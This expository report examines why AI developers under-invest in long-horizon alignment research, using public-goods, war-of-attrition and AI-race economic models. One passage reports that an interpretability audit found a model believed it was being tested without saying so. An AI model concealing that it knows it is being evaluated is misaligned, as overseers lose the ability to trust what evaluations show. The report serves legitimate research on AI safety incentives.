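# What drives AI developers to invest in long-horizon alignment research

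## Alignment research, its funders and the claim to be tested

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. The companies that build AI do a large part of it, and charities and governments pay for more. Some of this work improves the next product a company releases. Long-horizon alignment research aims at systems much more capable than today's, and its main benefit, if it comes at all, comes years later. A company deciding how much of it to fund faces both this delay and the likelihood that rivals who paid nothing will share the benefit.

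People use "alignment" loosely, which affects any count of spending on it. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and note that the emphasis today tends to be on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a narrower usage, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. Under that definition, nearly all product work would count as alignment, because it makes systems better at those tasks. The figures that companies publish usually cover safety research, which includes alignment research along with misuse prevention, testing, monitoring and sometimes security. Capability research, by contrast, aims to make AI able to do more.

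### Three examples, by lead time

A project's lead time is how long it takes, from the start, to produce a result that someone can use. In alignment research, lead times range from months to decades.

Teaching a current model to follow instructions is short-horizon alignment work. After its first round of training, a language model only continues the text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) names this method among the main tools of current alignment practice. On its web page *Alignment*, the AI company Anthropic describes similar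 work on its model Claude, which its researchers train to be helpful, harmless and honest. Customers notice the result, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for this work. Some critics think this reason displaces other reasons for doing alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes one of them, Dai, who wrote in 2025 that "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise".

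The lead time of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is harder to estimate. Developers can see every number inside a model without knowing what any of them are for. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide, describes the field's recent history. In 2023 researchers learned to link combinations of simulated neurons to concepts, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025 the links had come to look much vaguer, and for practical jobs such as lie detection they generally did no better than simpler methods. A funder in 2023 would have struggled to say whether useful results were two years away or twenty.

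The alignment research with the longest horizon is theory meant for systems beyond human ability. One branch, agent foundations, studies mathematically what it means for an agent to have goals and choose well. The online essay *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* treats it as the clearest case of work that could take humans decades to make practical, and contrasts it with interpretability, which more plausibly has uses soon.

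Short-horizon and long-horizon work overlap, and a single project can serve both, in which case its cost can't be assigned wholly to either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe a model's internal state in plain English and another copy to rebuild the original numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers are close, the description must have captured something about that state. This is basic research on reading what a model "thinks", but it also helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, revealing cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

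Research teams also change their time horizons. Anthropic's interpretability group long pursued a full understanding of how neural networks work, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the previous year the group had shifted substantially towards research likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anyone who measured long-horizon work by counting interpretability researchers would have missed both changes.

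AI systems may also shorten lead times. According to the essay on long-horizon research, capable systems could finish theory that people leave half done. A project that would take people decades might then produce useful results much sooner, provided that someone has developed it far enough for an AI system to take over.

### Who pays, and with what

Developers, philanthropies and governments all support alignment research with money, skilled staff time and compute (processing power on specialised chips).

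*The Alignment Project*, a fund the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, has backing from government bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. It offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, cloud computing credits, and advice from the institute's alignment team. The UK government also invited backers to invest venture capital in alignment startups.

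These resources do not substitute well for one another. A grant can hire a mathematician, but it cannot easily secure an experienced engineer's time inside a leading AI company, or enough chips to repeat that company's training runs. Within a developer, the trade-off between safety research and other work is clearest in compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between serving customers, capability research and safety research. While a chip runs a safety experiment, it earns no revenue and does not bring the next model any closer. Gan's reference case allocates 45 percent of chips to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

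In practice, safety and capability spending are hard to separate because the same computation can advance both. When Anthropic measured its own research compute in 2026, it classified work as capability work if it served both equally, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to draft a definition that could support legal or voluntary limits on capability work. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they would rather label too much as capability work than too little. Both rules give a lower figure for safety spending than a more generous count would.

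### Shares and amounts

A developer's spending on safety can rise while safety's share of its budget falls, if the total budget grows fast enough. For example, if Anthropic's total budget quadrupled in a year and its safety spending doubled, the share that goes to safety would halve.

Spending on an activity can grow while its share of the total falls, as happened with Anthropic's spending on serving customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), that cost rose from $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 to $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. The whole compute bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, so the serving share fell from at most 44 percent to at most 27 percent. A share can also rise while spending falls. If a company cuts its research budget from 100 to 50 and its alignment budget from 10 to 8, the alignment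 share rises from 10 to 16 percent.

This effect can be large. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If compute grew fourfold in a year, a team whose share fell from 8 percent to 2 percent would still have as many chips as before. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety also doubles in that time.

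Which measure to use depends on the question. The amount shows how many experiments researchers can run, while the share shows how much priority the company gives them relative to everything else it could do. The share may also matter for safety itself if the danger grows along with capability research. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share and not the amount, which is a substantive assumption that others could reject.

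### Late benefits and shared benefits

Most arguments about long-horizon spending depend on expectations about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline is a person's or company's estimate of when it will arrive. Ideally, a timeline gives a probability for each year rather than a single date, because someone whose best guess is ten years may still see a one-in-five chance of arrival within three, and that chance alone could justify some hurried work.

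Timelines matter partly because people and companies value distant gains less than near ones. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a decision-maker marks down future gains. At 5 percent a year, a benefit worth 100 in ten years counts as about 61 today. At 20 percent, which an investor in a risky young company might well demand, it counts as about 16. A shorter timeline raises the present value of alignment research by bringing its benefit closer, but it also leaves less time to finish the work. A project that takes eight years is worth little to someone who expects transformative AI in four, unless AI systems can speed the project up.

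A public good is something whose benefits nobody can withhold from those who did not pay, and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Economists call the first property non-excludability. A street lamp is an example. It lights the pavement for everyone who walks past, including a neighbour who refused to help pay for it, and one walker does not use up the light. That neighbour is free-riding, which means paying little or nothing for a good because others' spending will provide it. If every neighbour reasons the same way, the street stays dark, even though each of them would have preferred to pay a share and have the lamp.

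*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Compute, research funding and skilled people are private goods, because resources held by one company are unavailable to another. The knowledge they produce is often public. A company can keep a technique secret for a while, but in a field where open publication is common, the technique eventually influences practice elsewhere. Developers therefore pay the full cost of their safety research but capture only part of the benefit, so Blomquist and colleagues expect them to spend too little on it.

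The lamp comparison is imperfect because safety and capability work overlap. Some alignment findings also improve the product, which gives a company a private reason to pay for them. Casper and colleagues point out that competitors lose very little by sharing certain safety research, and that all of them suffer when an accident turns the public against AI. This gives a company a good reason to publish what it has already found, but a weaker reason to fund the research in the first place, since it would benefit just as much from research a rival published.

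### The threshold claim

The claim to be tested is that alignment investment stays low until decision-makers believe transformative AI is within some number of years, *N*, and then rises sharply. It is a prediction about what developers and funders will do, which differs from the view that they ought to spend more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports that second view. It compares how well off people would be in different scenarios and concludes that society significantly underinvests in safety and alignment research. Society could underinvest at every date, with no threshold at which spending rises sharply.

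As it stands, the claim is too easy to satisfy. If nobody fixes *N* in advance, any late rise in spending will fit some value of it. Fast steady growth can also look like a jump. Spending that doubles every year goes from 1 to 32 in five years, and more than half of the increase comes in the last year, even though the growth rate never changed. Better evidence would be a break in the growth rate or a sudden change in alignment's share of the budget, since measuring the share removes growth common to all departments.

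A jump in spending supports the claim only if a change in timelines caused it. A public accident, a new law, a surge of revenue or a better research tool could also cause one. Another explanation is especially hard to rule out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes an argument, used in favour of fast development, that progress in alignment depends on having more capable AI systems to study. If that is right, spending would rise late because the research becomes productive late, whatever anyone believed about timelines. The arrival of a more capable system also tends to shorten timelines, so both explanations predict a rise at about the same time.

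The best support for the claim would be a company that recorded a shorter timeline, had no accident or windfall, and then moved staff and compute into alignment within months. It would also help if organisations with shorter timelines had jumped first, although founders who worry about AI may hold short timelines and fund safety work for the same underlying reason. Several findings would count against it:

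- alignment spending that grows at a steady rate while timelines shorten
- jumps that follow accidents or regulation while timelines stay put
- heavy spending by people who think transformative AI is decades away
- stated timelines that fall below any plausible *N* without much change in budgets

The claim could also be true of alignment research as a whole but false of the long-horizon part. As timelines shorten, a developer might put more resources into work that produces results within a year and end projects that take ten. Lindsey's account of Anthropic's interpretability team describes a shift in that direction, but the reasons it gives include problems that already exist, such as misbehaviour in current models and the growing difficulty of monitoring them.

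### The evidence available

Economic models come first because they show what a self-interested developer would do under stated assumptions. They cover benefits shared with rivals, races between developers, and the effect of timelines on long projects. A model can show that a threshold is possible, and under which conditions, but not that any real company has one. Laboratory experiments follow, in which people play simplified races or face shared risks for modest sums. These test whether people behave as the models assume, though at stakes far below those of an AI company. The spending record comes last. It covers what developers devote to safety in compute, staff and papers, the occasions between 2023 and 2026 when they moved resources, and the grants of philanthropies and governments. It is the only direct evidence on real budgets, but it covers just a handful of companies that mostly choose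 what to disclose.

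## Models of shared benefit: why a developer pays for less research than all would gain from

The comparison with a street lamp suggests that developers will spend too little on alignment research, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is or whether free-riding between developers is the main reason. A small model helps with both questions. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates, so how its results change with the inputs matters more than any single result.

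### Four labs and one shared risk

Suppose that N companies (labs, for short) are building advanced AI. N here counts labs, not the years in the threshold claim. If any lab's system causes a catastrophe, every lab loses V, perhaps because governments shut the industry down. With no alignment research, the probability of catastrophe is p0. All labs can use all results, so the probability depends only on their total spending, x:

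p(x) = p0·e^(−x/k)

The constant k represents how expensive progress is. Every k dollars of research cuts the remaining probability to about 37 percent of what it was, so each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before.

A self-interested lab keeps paying as long as an extra dollar of research lowers its own expected loss by more than a dollar. That expected loss is V·p0·e^(−x/k), and an extra dollar lowers it by (V·p0/k)·e^(−x/k). Labs acting alone stop when this equals 1, which gives a total of

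x = k·ln(V·p0/k)

If the labs decided together, they would count what all of them stand to lose. N·V would replace V, and they would stop at

x = k·ln(N·V·p0/k)

The joint total is higher by k·ln N.

With four labs, a p0 of 20 percent, a V of $500 billion and a k of $10 billion, labs acting alone would spend a total of $10 billion × ln 10, or about $23 billion. They would spend $10 billion × ln 40, or about $37 billion, if they acted jointly. The extra $14 billion would lower the remaining probability from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If the labs split the research costs equally in both cases, acting jointly would reduce each lab's combined research costs and expected losses by about $4 billion.

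The labs would struggle to reach that outcome even if they could all do this arithmetic. Suppose they agree to pay $9.2 billion each and one lab secretly pays nothing. The probability of catastrophe rises to about 1.3 percent, which adds $3.8 billion to the cheating lab's expected losses, but that lab saves $9.2 billion, and every other lab has the same incentive to cheat.

More labs make the shortfall larger. A fifth lab would raise the joint total to $39 billion, because one more company would have something to lose, but the total that labs reach alone would stay at $23 billion. The economist Mancur Olson wrote in 1965 that "the larger a group is, the further it will fall short" of the best supply of a collective good (quoted in Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017, *Let Me, or Let George?*).

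With identical labs, the formula determines the total but not who pays, so any split that adds up to $23 billion is stable. If one lab has more to lose than the rest, it pays for everything. A lab with $800 billion at stake would want a total of $28 billion, and the other three, content with $23 billion, would contribute nothing. Blomquist and colleagues discuss states that might be in this position with AI safety, using Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. *On the private provision of public goods* shows, for public goods in general, that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total unchanged. In the four-lab example, a donor's dollar would likewise replace a lab's dollar until donations reached $23 billion.

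The formula also implies that labs spend nothing if V·p0 is smaller than k, because even the first dollar of research then costs more than it saves. With the numbers above, that happens when p0 is under 2 percent. If a group of labs gradually came to see the technology as more dangerous, they would spend nothing until their estimate of p0 passed 2 percent. Their spending would then climb from zero without a jump, reaching $9 billion at 5 percent and $23 billion at 20 percent. So this simple model does produce a threshold, but it is a level of perceived danger, not a number of years.

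### Losses that fall on everyone else

A catastrophe would also harm people outside the labs. Suppose it would cost society $50 trillion, including the labs' own losses. Replacing N·V with that figure gives $10 billion × ln 1,000, or about $69 billion.

| Whose losses count | Loss from a catastrophe | Total research spending | Remaining probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each lab's own | $500 billion | $23 billion | 2% |
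| All four labs' | $2 trillion | $37 billion | 0.5% |
| Society's | $50 trillion | $69 billion | 0.02% |

Solving the free-rider problem between labs would therefore close $14 billion of a $46 billion gap. The other $32 billion is research that even a united industry would not fund, because the benefit goes to people outside it. Losses outside the industry matter more than free-riding when society's loss exceeds N²·V, which is $8 trillion here. For an accident that ruined the labs and did little other harm, free-riding would be the bigger problem.

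Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the same distinction in a model of how fast labs develop AI. Each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed adds. A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff corrects for this, but it still differs from the social optimum because it ignores consumers' gains and losses outside the industry. The gap exists for smaller harms too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never consented. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in preventing it.

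Courts could in principle make labs pay for outside harm, which would raise V, but a company can't pay out more than it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that the largest technology companies could meet a sudden liability of $20 billion, while many AI startups might go bankrupt first. No company could cover a $50 trillion loss. Still, Trout does not think this limit is the main distortion. He expects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a disaster, and he looks for the explanation in competition between the labs. That is only an intuition, but it is a reason not to put too much weight on V in explaining what labs do.

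### Waiting for someone else to pay

So far we have assumed that labs can fund research in any amount. But some projects are useless if only partly funded, such as a testing facility that is half built or a theoretical programme that stops before its main result. If one lab's payment is enough to give everyone the benefit, each lab would prefer that another lab pay.

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed this kind of problem as a war of attrition, a game in which each player holds out, hoping that someone else will give way. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, summarize the set-up as one in which everyone values the good equally, but the cost of providing it differs between players and each knows only its own. Players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost eventually provides the good,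 but everyone goes without it until then.

How long labs wait depends on a trade-off described in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023). Suppose a project costs $2 billion and is worth $6 billion to each of four labs, which discount the future at 10 percent a year. Waiting delays a lab's net gain of $4 billion, which costs it $0.4 billion a year, but saves it $2 billion if a rival pays first. Paying and waiting are equally good when the chance that a rival pays is 20 percent a year, and waiting is better when the chance is higher. If the labs are identical, know one another's costs and values, and each pay at the rate that leaves the others indifferent between paying and waiting, someone pays after 3.75 years on average. With a very large number of labs, the average wait is five years. In both cases, each lab's expected gain is worth $4 billion today,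 the same as if it had paid on the first day, because the losses from delay cancel the expected savings from free-riding.

Li's main results concern players who differ from one another, as real labs do. A player who values the good more, or can supply it more cheaply, pays sooner. A player also pays sooner if others believe it is likely to value the good highly, because they expect it to pay soon and so wait longer themselves. By this reasoning, a lab that often warns about the dangers of AI could end up funding a larger share of the research, even if its rivals are privately just as worried.

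In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, nobody waits, because everyone knows everyone's costs and benefits and the good is useful only until a final date. As that date approaches, each player reaches a point after which paying is no longer worthwhile. The player who reaches that point last, who all else equal has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, knows that nobody else will step in at the end. Reasoning backwards, that player does best to pay immediately. If the final date is close enough, paying is not worthwhile for anyone, and the project never happens. AI companies keep much of the information about their costs and benefits to themselves, so the long wait seems the better guide to their behaviour.

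Some people want to be the one who pays, contrary to what these models assume. Bergstrom and colleagues put volunteers in groups where one member had missed out on a $10 bonus, and any other member could give up a small sum to help. Between 15 and 36 percent volunteered at the first possible moment, before finding out whether someone else would. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the group learned who had helped, and lowest when it cost $4 and helpers stayed anonymous. A few such people are enough when a single payment solves the problem. The experiment doesn't show whether a company, with investors to answer to and billions at stake, can act the same way.

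### Whether a lab can keep the benefit to itself

In the four-lab model, every finding is common property. The economist Kenneth Arrow viewed invention in general the same way in 1962. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing that AI labs be required to release small open versions of their models, applies his argument to frontier AI. According to the paper, a lab that shares may also get free research in return, because outside researchers who study the small model produce safety methods that the lab can use on its large one.

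Rivals cannot immediately copy all of a lab's research, though. Gan notes that labs keep some research private and release the rest after a delay. Papers also leave out much of what makes a method work, such as which training data to use and which failures to expect. A rival can try to get this know-how by hiring the staff who have it. Blomquist and colleagues use "club good" for something that many can share but that an owner can withhold, such as academic journals. An alignment method is close to a club good for as long as it stays secret.

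Secrecy can keep rivals from learning a lab's safety method, but they still benefit if the lab uses it to avoid causing a catastrophe.

Suppose that in the four-lab example each lab accounts for a quarter of the 20 percent risk, and its secret research reduces only its own quarter, at the same k. Each lab would spend $10 billion × ln 2.5, or $9.2 billion, because it couldn't rely on the others' results. The total would be about $37 billion, the same as under the joint plan, but the labs would have paid for much the same findings four times, and the remaining risk would be about 8 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The free-riding labs spent only $23 billion but reduced the risk to 2 percent because they shared their findings. High industry spending is therefore weak evidence that labs have overcome the problem.

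The model can also include revenue from research that improves a lab's product. Suppose every dollar spent brings back 75 cents, so that a dollar of research really costs the lab 25 cents. Four labs acting alone would then spend the joint total of $37 billion. To reach society's $69 billion, they would need to get back 99 cents on the dollar. Product revenue could therefore make up for free-riding between labs fairly easily, but it could hardly make up for the losses that labs ignore. It also supports only the research that customers will pay for.

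### Safety work that customers reward

For that kind of research, competition may even lead companies to do more than is good for their profits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots, which might damage their reputations by giving customers unqualified legal advice. Events run in a fixed order:

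1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each business bargains with it over a fee.
3. Each business adds safety training of its own.
4. The businesses compete for customers.

More training data means fewer accidents and so lower costs, with diminishing returns.

Tsoy finds that the competing businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain without subtracting its rivals' loss. With four businesses selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cut in costs is worth twice as much to the business that makes it as to the industry. Depending on how quickly extra training data stops helping, this difference could raise the level of safety a business aims for by around 40 percent.

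The provider's training makes every customer's chatbot safer, but in the basic model the provider suffers no accidents itself and gains only through the fees it charges. Bargaining gives it part of the value it creates. Suppose it gets half, under a subscription fee, and its general training data is only moderately useful for each customer's particular job. It might then do about a quarter of the safety training that would maximize industry profit, as long as the businesses still do some themselves. Together, the businesses would pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates separately, so they never make that offer. Tsoy says only that the provider "may" underinvest, because strong competition among its customers can have the opposite effect.

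The labs in this report correspond to the provider in the model, so Tsoy's more encouraging result applies to their customers, not to the labs. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers frequent, small errors that more training data reliably reduces, so it describes short-horizon alignment work. Companies in the model have no reason to fund research on systems that don't exist yet.

### Research that customers do not notice

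Trout covers the risks that Tsoy leaves out and examines whether compulsory insurance could make AI companies more careful. He works for a company in the AI insurance business, which may bias his proposals, but his diagnosis of the market doesn't depend on them. He argues that the first company to stop its models making up facts would win many customers, whereas preventing a rare disaster brings no clear advantage over competitors, because customers cannot tell which companies have made one less likely.

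Trout then distinguishes incremental from exploratory safety research. Incremental research, such as labs' extensive work on reinforcement learning from human feedback and its successors, makes small improvements to a method that already works. Exploratory research, such as looking for ways to build AI with mathematically provable safety guarantees, needs breakthroughs, and a lab has to pay for it long before there is anything to use. If it succeeds, the result is mostly an idea, and ideas spread to competitors more easily than machines or buildings do. Trout concludes that we should "strongly suspect" that labs supply too little exploratory research. This comes close to a direct argument that long-horizon alignment research suffers more from free-riding than alignment research in general.

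Trout's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said that safety research should get more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the total held steady but fewer people chose "much more". Trout reads this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. It might be, but the survey recorded what researchers would like, and the effect of a small change in wording is weak evidence of what labs spend.

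Labs also share a reputation. Trout compares them to American nuclear power companies, which realized after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 that they were, in a phrase he borrows, "hostages of each other". They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to the institute's members. Competitors can evidently police free-riding, although these companies started only after an accident and had the backing of a regulator that could revoke licences. Trout would like AI companies to form something similar before an accident happens, with a single insurer that funds safety research for all of them. But he concedes that an insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products. His proposal therefore leaves out the research with the longest horizon.

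### What society should spend

How far labs' spending falls short depends on what the right amount is. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate it with the methods economists use to value safety regulations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

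In the formal model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Spending lowers the risk along the same exponential curve as in the four-lab example, except that part of the risk remains however much anyone spends. Jones's baseline assumes a one-time risk of 1 percent, arriving after ten years, and counts only people alive today. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Counting one future generation as well raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

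Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones reruns the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. On average across the runs, society should spend 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It should spend at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and nothing in 33 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* also favours heavy spending.

The result is most sensitive to how much risk the money can remove. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending were only a fifth as effective, the ideal amount would be zero. The ideal amount also falls when research is very effective. If spending a year's GDP eliminated 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the ideal share would drop from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money would be needed. Jones's baseline is pessimistic about the effectiveness of research. It corresponds to a k of around $40 trillion,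 about four thousand times the $10 billion in the four-lab example. With a k of $10 billion and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the ideal total is roughly $75 billion over the decade, a tiny fraction of 1 percent of GDP.

The claim that society should spend at least 1 percent of GDP holds only if research is expensive but can still reduce the risk. Jones assumes a range for how effective research is rather than estimating it. The spending in the model covers every way of reducing extinction risk from AI, including preventing deliberate misuse, not only alignment research. Jones does not model who should pay, but remarks that the labs' actions have "huge externalities" and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

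Jones also varies how soon the danger arrives. If it is five years away, society should spend 16.9 percent of GDP a year. The figure is 15.8 percent at ten years and 10.2 percent at twenty. The ideal budget rises gradually as the date gets closer, and it is already large two decades ahead. If actual spending fits the threshold claim, it departs from the ideal budget in Jones's model, and the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as competition between labs or the time that research takes.

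## Models of races: how competition divides resources between speed and safety

In the models of shared benefit, alignment research costs a lab only money. In race models, it also delays the lab's next AI system, so a rival is more likely to reach the most valuable technology first. This gives labs a reason to underinvest even in safety work whose benefits they could keep to themselves, which free-riding can't explain.

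### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) introduced the simple model that later work on AI races builds on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

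A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If another team succeeds first, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ. In return, its AI is more likely to fail by ε, but this matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

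s = µ/(e·n)

If the formula gives a number above 1, teams take complete precautions. Otherwise, every additional team makes all of them less careful. A team in a crowded race probably won't finish first, so it gives little weight to the flaws its AI would have. A large µ makes teams more careful, because skill then mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

More information makes the race more dangerous. With e at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

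| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know they are weak take risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, even a strong team cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. In this model, ignorance is always safest. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low.

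Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are five teams than when there are two.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

The teams in that model choose how careful to be, but they have no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models labs that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a lab's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

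They find that when more labs share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A simplified example, with numbers that are not from their paper, shows why. Suppose a lab's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed. With two equal labs, one that raises its spending on speed by 10 percent improves its chance by 2.4 percentage points. With ten labs, it gains only 0.9 points, a bit over a third as much. But the expected harm to the lab from neglecting safety falls further, to a fifth, because its own safety matters only if it wins, and it now wins one time in ten instead of one in two.

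In a large enough market, labs race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Again with made-up numbers, suppose that a lab earns $100 billion if it builds AGI safely, that a catastrophe costs every lab $100 billion, and that competition has pushed the risk of catastrophe to 60 percent. The winner can expect $40 billion in gains and $60 billion in losses, for a net loss of $20 billion. It would do better if nobody built AGI. But if it drops out and a rival wins, it earns nothing and still faces the expected loss of $60 billion, so it stays in the race. Dziuda uses this argument in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy to help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while pushing to develop it.

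The size of the catastrophe does not affect that choice. If it cost each lab $500 billion, winning would be worth −$260 billion and losing −$300 billion, so the lab would still be $40 billion better off winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds this effect in a model of when to deploy AGI and calls it the cancellation effect. Tan concludes that smaller disasters along the way will not deter anyone, because the prize for being first remains.

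The cancellation depends on rivals going ahead with equally dangerous systems whatever the lab does. A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals has an even stronger reason to race. If its own system carries a 40 percent risk, winning is worth $20 billion to it, while a rival's win is worth −$60 billion. But the lab might do better to drop out if that would persuade rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a lab can sometimes benefit from a believable commitment to caution, because its competitors then slow down too.

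Giving labs more resources always brings AGI closer in their model, but the effect on safety depends on the number of labs. When there are few, they can use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer. Once there are enough labs that AGI's expected value is negative, giving each lab more resources raises the risk of catastrophe. So under this model, a surge in a lab's revenue doesn't necessarily make its AI safer.

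### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A lab in a race has two incentives to move fast. It wants the prize, and its rivals bear part of the danger it creates. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates these incentives. It models three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

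If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value at the end. Arriving a year before two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning it from a third to 55 percent. A lab deciding whether to accept another month of delay weighs these lost chances against the danger that the delay would remove. It accepts only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period) by at least

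N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of industry value (0.5). The first term is N·r instead of r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its speed adds. With three labs, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so a racing lab demands a reduction in danger of about 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay. A shared rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff requires a reduction of only 0.25 points.

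| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The prize's apparent effect depends partly on which incentive is removed first, because each incentive strengthens the other. Removing the prize first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule. If labs first had to count all the danger they create, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent with the prize still in place, and removing the prize would then close only 39 percent of the original gap.

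The sharp effect of competitor numbers in the table also depends on the assumption that each lab's share of the danger shrinks as labs join, so that the same research effort carries the same total risk. If every lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may put less into capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs.

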